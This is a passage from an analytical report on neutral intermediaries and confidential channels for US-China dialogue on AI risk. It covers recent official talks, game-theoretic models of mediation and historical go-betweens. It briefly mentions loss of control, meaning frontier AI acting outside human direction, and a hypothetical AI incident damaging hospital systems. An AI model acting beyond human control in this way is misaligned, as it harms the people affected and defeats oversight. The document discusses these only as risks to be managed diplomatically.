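# Neutral Intermediaries and Confidential Channels for US-China Dialogue on AI Risk

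## Unofficial channels, go-betweens and the state of US-China talks on AI

Unofficial and third-party diplomacy means passing information between governments through people other than their own accredited diplomats. Rival states have used neutral countries, private mediators, and meetings of scholars or retired officials. They have done so when they had no embassies in each other's capitals, when talking openly would have hurt a leader politically, or when officials had no time to think a problem through.

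Since about 2019, American and Chinese experts have met in this way to discuss artificial intelligence and national security. Concern about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has recently led their governments to talk too. Such a model might help a criminal group break into banks or design a pathogen. It might also act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop, which specialists call loss of control. A malfunction in one country could look like an attack to the other. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for AI incidents, which are events in which a system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm.

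### The terms

Diplomats and scholars sort these contacts with a handful of labels.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Track I | Official talks between governments | US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI |
| Track 1.5 | Unofficial talks that serving officials also attend, in a private capacity | The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, helped run US-China talks of this kind on nuclear strategy from 2004 to 2019 |
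| Track II | Unofficial talks among experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments | The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing lead a dialogue on AI and national security |
| Back channel | A secret line between decision-makers, or people they have authorised, that bypasses the normal diplomatic route | From 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, dealt privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and left the State Department out |
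| Good offices | Help from a third party that provides a venue or passes messages without proposing terms | Pakistan passed messages between Washington and Beijing before Kissinger's secret trip to China in 1971 |
| Mediation | Help from a third party that also proposes terms | At Camp David in 1978 President Carter's team drafted terms for Egypt and Israel |
| Protecting power | A state that represents one country's interests in another when the two have no diplomatic relations | Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980 |

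The labels overlap because they describe different aspects of a contact. The tracks describe who takes part, "back channel" describes how secret the contact is and who authorised it, and "good offices" and "mediation" describe what an outsider does. In 1971, for example, Pakistan offered good offices to two governments that were running a back channel. A go-between, or intermediary, is any third-party state, organisation or person that carries messages or convenes meetings between rivals.

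### Ideas, messages and warnings

People use channels to develop ideas, carry messages and give urgent warnings, and a channel that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

Developing ideas takes time, expertise and some freedom to be wrong. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, made the case for Track II in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026). He said that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. Outsiders do, and they can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes". A government can credibly say that it did not authorise what the participants said, and can then adopt the useful parts or ignore all of it. Edelman has an interest in the format, but he also acknowledged that Track II can never claim more access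 than Track I.

Carrying a message requires that access. The sender must believe that the message will reach someone with the power to act on it, and reach them unchanged. The recipient must believe that it comes from the other side's leadership. Expertise matters little, so a Swiss ambassador who knows nothing about AI may be a better messenger than a professor with brilliant ideas about testing AI models.

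Warnings also have to get through quickly. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Both countries had embassies, diplomats and telephones. A warning line therefore needs people on duty at both ends who have permission to answer, which is different from a good relationship between scholars who meet twice a year.

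### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. Afterwards, the US called the discussion "candid and constructive" and China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But the two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

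The standard explanation is that the delegations did not match. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives much the same account and adds that the Chinese side wanted relief from export controls.

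The delegations did not divide entirely into experts and diplomats. According to an analysis that the newsletter Geopolitechs published after the meeting, the Chinese side also included people from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, rather than the arms control department, which handles negotiations on global AI governance. That choice suggests that Beijing treated the meeting mainly as part of US-China relations, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas Washington treated it as a professional exchange about risk.

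Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs Brookings' China centre, puts more of the blame on preparation. In the Brookings podcast he called the Biden-era attempt "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. He probably has a point, because analysts still describe the subject of the meeting differently. MacCarthy and Schonander say it was about military applications of AI, and Singer says the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks.

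Geopolitechs called the Geneva meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and considered it a success that the meeting took place. Six months later, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing that statement. A promised second round never took place, and by the newsletter's account the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

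### Beijing, May 2026

A new AI model, Claude Mythos, restarted the talks. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander treat this as the turning point. Anthropic shared Mythos with a group of organisations so that they could repair their systems, but it included no Chinese institutions and refused a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

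President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an American one, a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Trump was less definite in a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs reproduces, saying that guardrails were hard to propose between competitors and, a moment later, that "we want to have some guardrails".

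Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest, but they were delayed. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides now planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in late September.

### Washington, September 2026

The meeting in New York on 20 September was a trade meeting. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic negotiations, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in a single sentence at the end and names no technical expert on either side. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each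 other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In July MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both governments to pair senior officials with specialists and to keep trade disputes out of the talks, but on the public evidence the New York meeting did neither.

Four days later Trump received Xi at the White House. Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

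The summit nevertheless produced a text, in two differing versions. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists seventh a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The versions also differ slightly on dates. Beijing said that the next exchange would occur "in" November, while Washington said "by" November; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the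 two passages together. The word "next" suggests that both governments counted New York as the first exchange.

Neither version defines an incident or specifies what a notification should contain. The same summit also produced a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) covers alongside the AI channel. The published texts do not connect the memorandum to the AI channel.

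### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent set out Washington's aims for the next round, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue lists neither subject.

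Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi publicly asked for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) report. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

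Bessent's wording varies in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. He first speaks of "any military decisions" and then of no "major military operation" starting without a human being. The broader version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the narrower one might not. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

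On 17 November the governments had still announced no separate date for the AI exchange due by that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' own conversation could arguably count. But Bessent had promised an exchange of testing methods, which the presidents could not have carried out in a few minutes. The Reuters report of his remarks afterwards covers military AI, chips and trade but mentions no working session on AI. On this evidence, the November round is best treated as unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

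### What the two sides hold against each other

The oldest grievance is over US restrictions on sales of advanced AI processors to China, which Chinese officials have raised at nearly every opportunity since Geneva. On the Monday of the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to further limit Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. That Friday, AsiaOne reports, Bessent presented the agreement on military AI as unaffected by the competition.

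American analysts mostly want to keep chips out of the safety talks. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, but add a condition that would matter to Beijing, which is that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, for instance by pressing Chinese companies to stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Chinese suspicion on this point has some basis, since Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in the same article, wants the dialogue to aim at agreements placing "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

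A newer dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. Lim and Kok name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, and Beijing called the charge groundless. The dispute damages a safety channel more than an ordinary trade dispute would. Companies build and run the frontier models, so any useful incident report has to start with them, and the US government has now formally accused several of the Chinese companies of theft. An American lab that thinks its rivals are copying its model will be reluctant to describe how that model fails.

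The two governments also have different priorities, although the difference has shifted. In 2024, according to Geopolitechs, American experts kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks from advanced AI seriously. Chinese experts were more concerned with their country's right to develop the technology and with how far export controls would go. They also doubted that the United States would regulate its own companies, since Congress had passed no law to do so. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, and Washington avoided words like "rules" and "standards".

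By 2026 Chinese and American experts had moved closer together on the risks. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. Around the May summit, Chinese scholars proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to report incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included loss of control in her list of subjects, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone, as translated in the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent's remarks that same week supported her concern. He said the talks were possible because America was ahead, and The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes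 him as saying the plan was to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and roll them out to the world.

The two leaders' roles now look almost reversed, with Xi asking for safeguards and Trump resisting them. Xi's words are limited evidence of China's intentions, since restraint is easier to recommend when the other side is ahead. Alarm about AI also does not make Americans more trusting of China. In a September essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

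### The question for unofficial routes

Before September 2026, the argument for unofficial channels was that the two governments were not talking about AI risk, so somebody else should. That argument no longer holds, because officials now have a forum of their own. A sceptic can now argue that scholars and neutral states should step aside, since parallel talks may only cause confusion.

The official forum is limited, however. Its founding text is three sentences long, its timetable has followed the leaders' travel, and its best-documented session was an agenda item at a trade negotiation. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, points out that private companies have no part in it. Outsiders might be able to fill some of these gaps, such as by preparing an agenda that both delegations recognise or agreeing on what "incident" means. Other gaps may be beyond them,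 because a professor or a Swiss diplomat cannot make a ministry answer the telephone at night. Now that official talks exist, what can unofficial or third-party channels still add, and for which of the three jobs?

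## What a go-between can add to direct talks

The American and Chinese governments can already speak to each other, so a third party is useful only if it adds something direct talks cannot. The benefit usually suggested is credibility. Suppose an AI system in one country disables hospital computers in the other, and the first government calls it an accident. That may be true, but a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing, so the second government learns nothing from the assurance.

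Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and matters only if it changes what the listener believes. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing. Two friends choosing a place to meet have no reason to mislead each other, but rivals often do. A government can make itself believed by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, but such proof is itself dangerous in a crisis.

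*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) gives a small example of how this mistrust can lead to war. Two countries dispute territory worth 1 in total. War would cost the first country 0.1. It would cost the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. Suppose the first country would win a war 40% of the time. If it demands half the territory, the second will always agree. If it demands 0.9, the second will agree only if war would cost it 0.5, and otherwise they fight. The bigger demand is worth 0.6 to the first country on average and the smaller one only 0.5, so the first country makes the bigger demand, even though this creates a 50% chance of war.

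Talking first does not help. The second country would get 0.1 of the territory if it admitted that war would hurt it badly, but 0.5 if the first country believed it was tough. So it claims to be tough whether or not it is, and the first country ignores the claim. Sending the same words through a Swiss ambassador changes nothing unless the ambassador adds something to them. In the formal literature on what a third party might add, "mediator" means any third party, including one that only passes on information.

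### The trouble with wanting peace

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that neither side should believe a neutral outsider who sincerely wants to prevent a war, even though such a person is the natural choice for a go-between.

In his model, one country holds something that a rival may be willing to fight for. A mediator gets a private clue, right more often than not, about whether the rival would fight. The mediator advises the holder, the holder makes an offer, and the rival accepts it or fights. The mediator is worse off if they fight and may also care about the terms.

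If the clue suggests that the rival will not fight and the mediator says so, the holder will offer less, which raises the risk of war because the clue could be wrong. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore say that the rival is ready to fight, whatever the clue suggests. The holder can work this out and will disregard the claim, even when it is true.

Kydd's solution is a mediator biased towards the side it advises, the holder. Such a mediator would be glad to report that no concession is necessary, so the holder can believe it when it says that one is. Kydd measures bias on a scale from 0, for no interest in the terms, to 1, for as much interest as the holder has, and a mediator can score above 1. With the values he uses for his illustrations, the mediator's clue about whether the rival will fight is wrong 40% of the time. If the clue suggests that the rival will not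 fight, reporting it honestly carries a 20% risk of war, while lying carries a risk of only about 3%. His formulas imply that the mediator will be honest only if its bias is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Below that range, it exaggerates the threat to keep the peace, and above it, it hides real threats to spare the holder a concession.

The minimum lean depends heavily on how accurate the clue is. If the clue is wrong only 10% of the time, the minimum drops to about 0.17. A mediator with very good evidence hardly needs to favor one side, because honestly reporting that the rival will back down then carries little risk.

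Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent word to the Argentine junta that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and the junta's leader did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Moscow was warning Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. The cases are suggestive, but they don't test the surprising part of the theory because neither man was neutral. Milosevic had also been under bombardment for months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared his aims and the invasion threat mattered little.

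The people who know a government best have often spent years with its officials and come to sympathise with them. Haig's long association with the British let him judge their resolve but also made him useless to Argentina.

### Two replies

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Rauchhaus and Kydd disagree partly because they define their terms differently. Kydd's neutral mediator does not care who gets what, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers a settlement between the two that the parties are considering. Under some conditions, a mediator with that preference can be honest without hurting its own interests. But both models assume that the mediator has its own source of information from the start.

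Kydd (2006) partly revised his earlier position in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, which gives the mediator a different job, persuading two parties that they can trust each other. In a single encounter, the mediator is credible only if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and do not find conflict too costly. A mediator interested only in cooperation is still not credible, and neither is a partisan.

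He adds that a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference. This is probably the best theoretical argument for using a country such as Switzerland, which has no obvious stake in who leads in AI but would lose future work if either side caught it lying. It also gives an established go-between an advantage over a new one, however well-meaning.

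### Where the information comes from

All of this assumes that the mediator has information of its own. Fey and Ramsay proved that a mediator who knows only what the two sides choose to tell it adds nothing, because they could reach the same outcomes by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator wants, however many times it travels between the two sides, and whether it does so in public or in private.

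The proof assumes that each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, which includes its resolve. It also assumes that the mediator cannot check what the two sides tell it or reward or punish anyone, and that either side can reject a deal and fight instead.

Under those conditions, if the other side will believe the mediator, each government has a reason to lie and will claim to be tough. A government can safely tell the truth when the other side will not believe the mediator, but then the truth does not influence the other side. Fey and Ramsay complete the proof by constructing a direct conversation that reproduces any mediated result. Each side announces its type and a random number, and the two numbers together replace any random choice the mediator might have made.

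A footnote in their paper also narrows Kydd's claim. A mediator that has independent access to the truth and is indifferent even between war and peace can report honestly, because it has no reason to mislead. So in Kydd's model, a mediator's wish for peace damages its credibility, rather than its neutrality as such. Few foreign ministries could meet both conditions, but a laboratory hired to examine computer logs might come closer.

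Fey and Ramsay cite Robert Gates as a mediator who brought information of his own. Washington sent him to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis, and he shared findings from American intelligence and war games about what a war would do to each country. But satellites and war games cannot show how much a leader is willing to sacrifice, so a mediator mostly depends on the leader's word for that.

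Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that messengers can still be useful. Washington and Beijing can already talk through their embassies, but a president who publicly resists AI guardrails might prefer to explore them privately. A go-between would then make a conversation possible, but it would give the two governments no more reason to believe each other than direct talks would.

### Keeping each side guessing

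*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that a mediator with no information, money or power of its own can still help by controlling what each side learns about the other.

In their model each of two rivals is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. Each reports to the mediator in confidence. The mediator then proposes a division of whatever they are fighting over, or gives up, in which case they fight. For illustration, suppose that war destroys 30% of the prize, that a strong side always beats a weak one, and that each side has an even chance of being strong. Solving their equations for those values gives the mediator this policy:

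- If both sides report that they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
- If one reports strength and the other weakness, it proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side five times in eight, and an equal split the other three times.
- If both report that they are strong, it proposes an equal split half the time and walks away the other half.

A strong side that knew its rival was weak would refuse an equal split, because it could get 70% of the prize by fighting. But the mediator also proposes equal splits when both sides are strong, so a strong side that is offered one puts the chance that its rival is also strong at about 57%. At those odds, fighting would yield half the prize on average, no more than the split, so the strong side has no reason to refuse. The risk that the mediator will walk away discourages weak sides from pretending to be strong.

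When the go-between follows this policy, war breaks out 12.5% of the time. If the rivals instead tell each other their strength directly, a strong side always knows when its opponent is weak, and the best arrangement that keeps both sides honest leads to war 20% of the time. But direct talks can do just as well when strong rivals are rare and war is not too destructive.

Hörner and his co-authors reach a different answer from Fey and Ramsay because the rivals in their model hide how strong they are, rather than how much they dread war. A country will do better in a war against a weak opponent, so its willingness to fight depends on what it knows about the opponent's strength. An opponent's dread of war doesn't change how well the country would do on the battlefield, so concealing it achieves nothing. AI involves both kinds of secret. An unreleased model's capabilities would affect both countries'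 prospects in a confrontation, while how much growth a government would give up for safety is closer to a private preference. A discreet mediator might help with the first kind, but probably not with the second.

A harder practical problem is that the mediator has to be ready to abandon the talks, knowing that a fight may follow, and both sides have to believe the mediator would do it. Hörner and colleagues accept that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Professional mediators with long careers might manage it, but it is hard to picture a small neutral state walking away from the United States and China during a crisis.

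Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a simplified version of the model. Their subjects negotiated over a shared resource by sending messages either to each other or to a computer that followed the best mediation policy. Subjects were significantly more honest with the computer, and especially more willing to admit weakness, but they did not reach peace more often.

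A strong player accepts the equal split only because the odds are exactly balanced, so if even a few weak players claim to be strong, fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues found that when subjects departed from the theory, they reduced their own payoffs only slightly but caused a good deal of extra conflict.

*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) suggests a different use for private meetings. In its model, the parties do not fully know what a settlement is worth to them, and a mediator who moves back and forth between them helps each one find out. This role seems closer to that of an expert dialogue than a crisis messenger. Governments that have just begun to discuss AI incidents may not yet know what they want from an agreement about them.

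### What the data show about knowledge and bias

The best support for the idea that mediators need their own information comes from Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008). Savun scored mediators on their diplomatic representation in the disputing countries, their trade with them and their military alliances with them, on the theory that such ties are sources of information. The statistical model estimated both whether mediation would happen and whether it would succeed. Fey and Ramsay reproduce the predictions:

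| Mediator's information | Predicted chance that mediation occurs | Predicted chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Low | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| High | 55.9% | 39.7% |

Success is about 28 times as likely at the top of the scale as at the bottom, but this difference probably overstates the value of knowledge. A country with embassies, trade and alliances can also offer inducements and make threats, and it is more likely to favour one side. The measure cannot easily separate these effects from the effect of what the mediator knows.

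*Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) argues that combatants find it harder to mislead an experienced diplomat who knows the country, the fighters and local civil society.

Fey and Ramsay ran their own test on 688 disputes that began between 1937 and 1984. They separated third parties who carried messages without any earlier fact-finding from those who arbitrated or got negotiations started. Arbitrating or starting negotiations roughly doubled the odds that a dispute would end in a given phase. Carrying messages raised the odds by about half, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a 40% reduction to more than a tripling. Fey and Ramsay treat the results as support for their theorem, but it would be safer to call them inconclusive, particularly as the two estimates are not far apart.

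In the same analysis, a more modest form of help had better results. The odds that a dispute would end almost tripled when a third party stated the issues or provided good offices, which in these data meant a meeting place or support materials. Some of that effect may be due to timing, since third parties may offer a meeting place when they can see that the rivals are ready to settle.

Fey and Ramsay also cite a laboratory experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, in which 212 students negotiated a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board did not improve the negotiators' average results and may have worsened them. But agreements were more likely with such a mediator than with none, which fits the theory less well.

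The evidence on third-party bias is divided. Kydd cites work by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions went with longer conflicts than biased ones. Rauchhaus found the reverse for mediators, using the same dataset of disputes as Fey and Ramsay. The dataset ranks third parties' bias on a five-point scale. Beber (2012) also argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*.

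Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, looked at the contents of peace agreements in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. He argues that neutral mediators, who mainly want the war to end, hurry the parties into weaker agreements. Biased mediators try to protect their own side, and their agreements are more likely to include arrangements such as power-sharing. Researchers studying the same war could therefore prefer different mediators, depending on whether they measure success by whether an agreement is signed or by what it contains.

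The other difficulty is that nobody assigns mediators at random. Beber argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. A theoretical paper, *Biased Mediation*, finds that disputants will accept a biased mediator only if the bias is not too great, and that a biased mediator they accept can be as effective as a neutral one. If that is right, the record overstates how effective biased mediators are in general, because it leaves out the most biased ones, whom disputants would not accept.

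These studies do not settle whether Washington and Beijing should look for a neutral go-between or a friendly one. They also concern wars and armed crises, which are different problems from a technical incident with a disputed cause.

### Accident or attack: an illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows what a go-between would have to do in such an incident. An AI system in a rival's territory has caused serious damage. The injured state thinks there is a 60% chance that this was an accident, and will stand down only if its estimate rises above 75%. The rival says it was an accident, but it would say so whether or not that was true, so the estimate stays at 60%.

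If a go-between wants calm above all else and says "accident" after every incident, its statement adds nothing to what the injured state already knows. Suppose that state had put the probability of an accident at 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, leaves it unchanged at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

Suppose the go-between has its own investigators, who never mistake an accident for an attack and recognise 80% of attacks, and that it truthfully reports what they find. It then reports "accident" after every accident and after the 20% of attacks that the investigators miss. The chance that an "accident" report is correct is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.88, so the injured state stands down.

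This works only because the go-between will sometimes report an attack. It does so in 32% of cases (0.4 × 0.8), and the injured state then knows for certain that its rival attacked it. If the go-between were unwilling to report attacks, it could not calm things down in the other 68%.

The injured state also has to allow for a cover-up. It stands down only if an "accident" report raises the probability of an accident above 0.75. For that to happen, fewer than half of all attacks can be reported as accidents, whether because the investigators missed them or because the go-between hid them. With investigators this good, the state can tolerate a go-between that conceals up to about three-eighths of the attacks it discovers. If the state suspects it of concealing half, the probability reaches only 0.71 and the state does not stand down.

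If the go-between has no investigators and relies on what the accused government tells it, its honesty makes no difference. A guilty government would deny everything, the go-between would accurately pass on the denial, and the figure would be 0.6 again. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is about bargaining over hidden costs, so it does not strictly cover this case, but the difficulty is the same.

The calculation also assumes, generously, that investigators never mistake an accident for an attack. If they made that mistake in one accident out of ten, a report of an accident would still raise the injured state's estimate of the chance of an accident to 87%. But 6% of the time the go-between would accuse an innocent rival, and the injured state would then put the chance of an accident at only 16%.

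### What makes a go-between useful

Independent information is the most valuable thing a go-between can add, especially for warnings. A foreign ministry that knows only what Washington and Beijing tell it can deliver a warning but cannot vouch for it. To vouch for it, the ministry would need its own investigators or access to evidence that the accused government does not control. Good evidence also eases the problem of motive, because it lowers the minimum lean in Kydd's model.

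A go-between also needs something at stake, such as its reputation or interests it shares with the listener, so that the listener can see why it would tell an unwelcome truth. Relying on shared interests suggests using two go-betweens, one for each side. Washington might believe a friendly government that examined the evidence and concluded that a Chinese incident was an accident, but Beijing would need to hear about an American incident from somebody else. Research on civil wars offers some support for this. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* combines the biases of all the mediators in each mediation attempt between 1989 and 2005 and finds that balanced efforts were more likely to produce an agreement.

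The case for discretion is weaker if the aim is to strike a bargain, since the laboratory subjects confided in the mediator but still fought just as often. Their willingness to confide is more useful in talks meant to develop ideas, such as how to test a model or what an incident report should contain. Candour is much of what participants need in those talks, and they don't have to agree on how to divide anything at the end.

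## The record of neutral states as message carriers

Most states that have carried messages between enemies had no evidence of their own to add. They had an ambassador in each capital, or a ruler whom both sides would receive, and passed on what each side gave them. The famous cases mostly ended well, partly because successes are more likely to become famous. Intermediaries were also active throughout the US-Iran talks of 2025 and 2026, but the two countries still fought.

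### Pakistan, 1969 to 1971

On a visit to Pakistan in August 1969, President Nixon asked its military ruler, Yahya Khan, to help him exchange secret messages with China, according to an article in the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times. The United States did not recognise China's Communist government, and neither country had an embassy in the other. They did have some direct contact through their ambassadors in Warsaw, who had met on and off for years, most recently in early 1970. But those meetings ran through the State Department, and Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the matter in the White House.

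Declassified papers that Burr (2002) edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that in the autumn of 1970 Kissinger was trying to reach Beijing through Yahya, through the Romanian president Nicolae Ceausescu, and through an old French friend, Jean Sainteny, who knew people at the Chinese embassy in Paris, all at the same time. The first important answer came through Yahya in December, when Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, Agha Hilaly, brought the White House a message from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. The White House replied within days and then heard nothing for four months. Kissinger was about to try Sainteny again when Hilaly delivered Zhou's answer on 27 April 1971.

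Pakistan also arranged Kissinger's trip to Beijing. According to The News, another Pakistani newspaper, Kissinger boarded a Pakistani airliner in Rawalpindi at four in the morning on 9 July and found four Chinese officials already seated. He spent 17 of the next 48 hours with Zhou, and Nixon went to Beijing the following February. About eight and a half months passed between Nixon's October 1970 meeting with Yahya and Kissinger's landing.

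Burr cites research by the historian Chen Jian showing that in 1969 two Chinese marshals had already recommended playing "the card of the United States" against Moscow, so Pakistan did not have to persuade anybody.

Relying on a single messenger, Yahya, made it harder to criticise him. Soon after Zhou's answer arrived, Nixon wrote on a policy paper dated 28 April 1971: "To all hands. Don't squeeze Yahya at this time." *The Tilt* (Gandhi 2002), another collection from the same archive, includes the note. Yahya's army was then killing civilians in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Kissinger later wrote that he had wanted to protect the channel until his trip. Nixon also had Cold War reasons to support Pakistan, so the channel does not explain the whole policy.

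### Algeria, 1980 to 1981

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and for ten months no intermediary could help resolve the crisis. UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim tried in January 1980 and a UN commission tried in March. Mark Feldman, then a State Department lawyer, recalls in an oral history that both failed (Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, 2022). Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, would not talk to the Americans or to any intermediary.

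Then Iran's position changed. In September, Khomeini named four conditions for releasing the 52 hostages. Parliament approved them on 2 November, and the next day Algeria told Washington in a note that Iran was ready to negotiate. A Reuters report in The Press, *Envoys to present hostage terms* (1980), says that Iran chose Algeria, while the opening of the Government of Algeria's *Algiers Accords* (1981) says that both governments asked it to serve as intermediary. Algeria had relations with both governments. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages* (1981), its negotiators let it be known that they had no sympathy for Iran's largest financial demand, but they did not condemn Iran.

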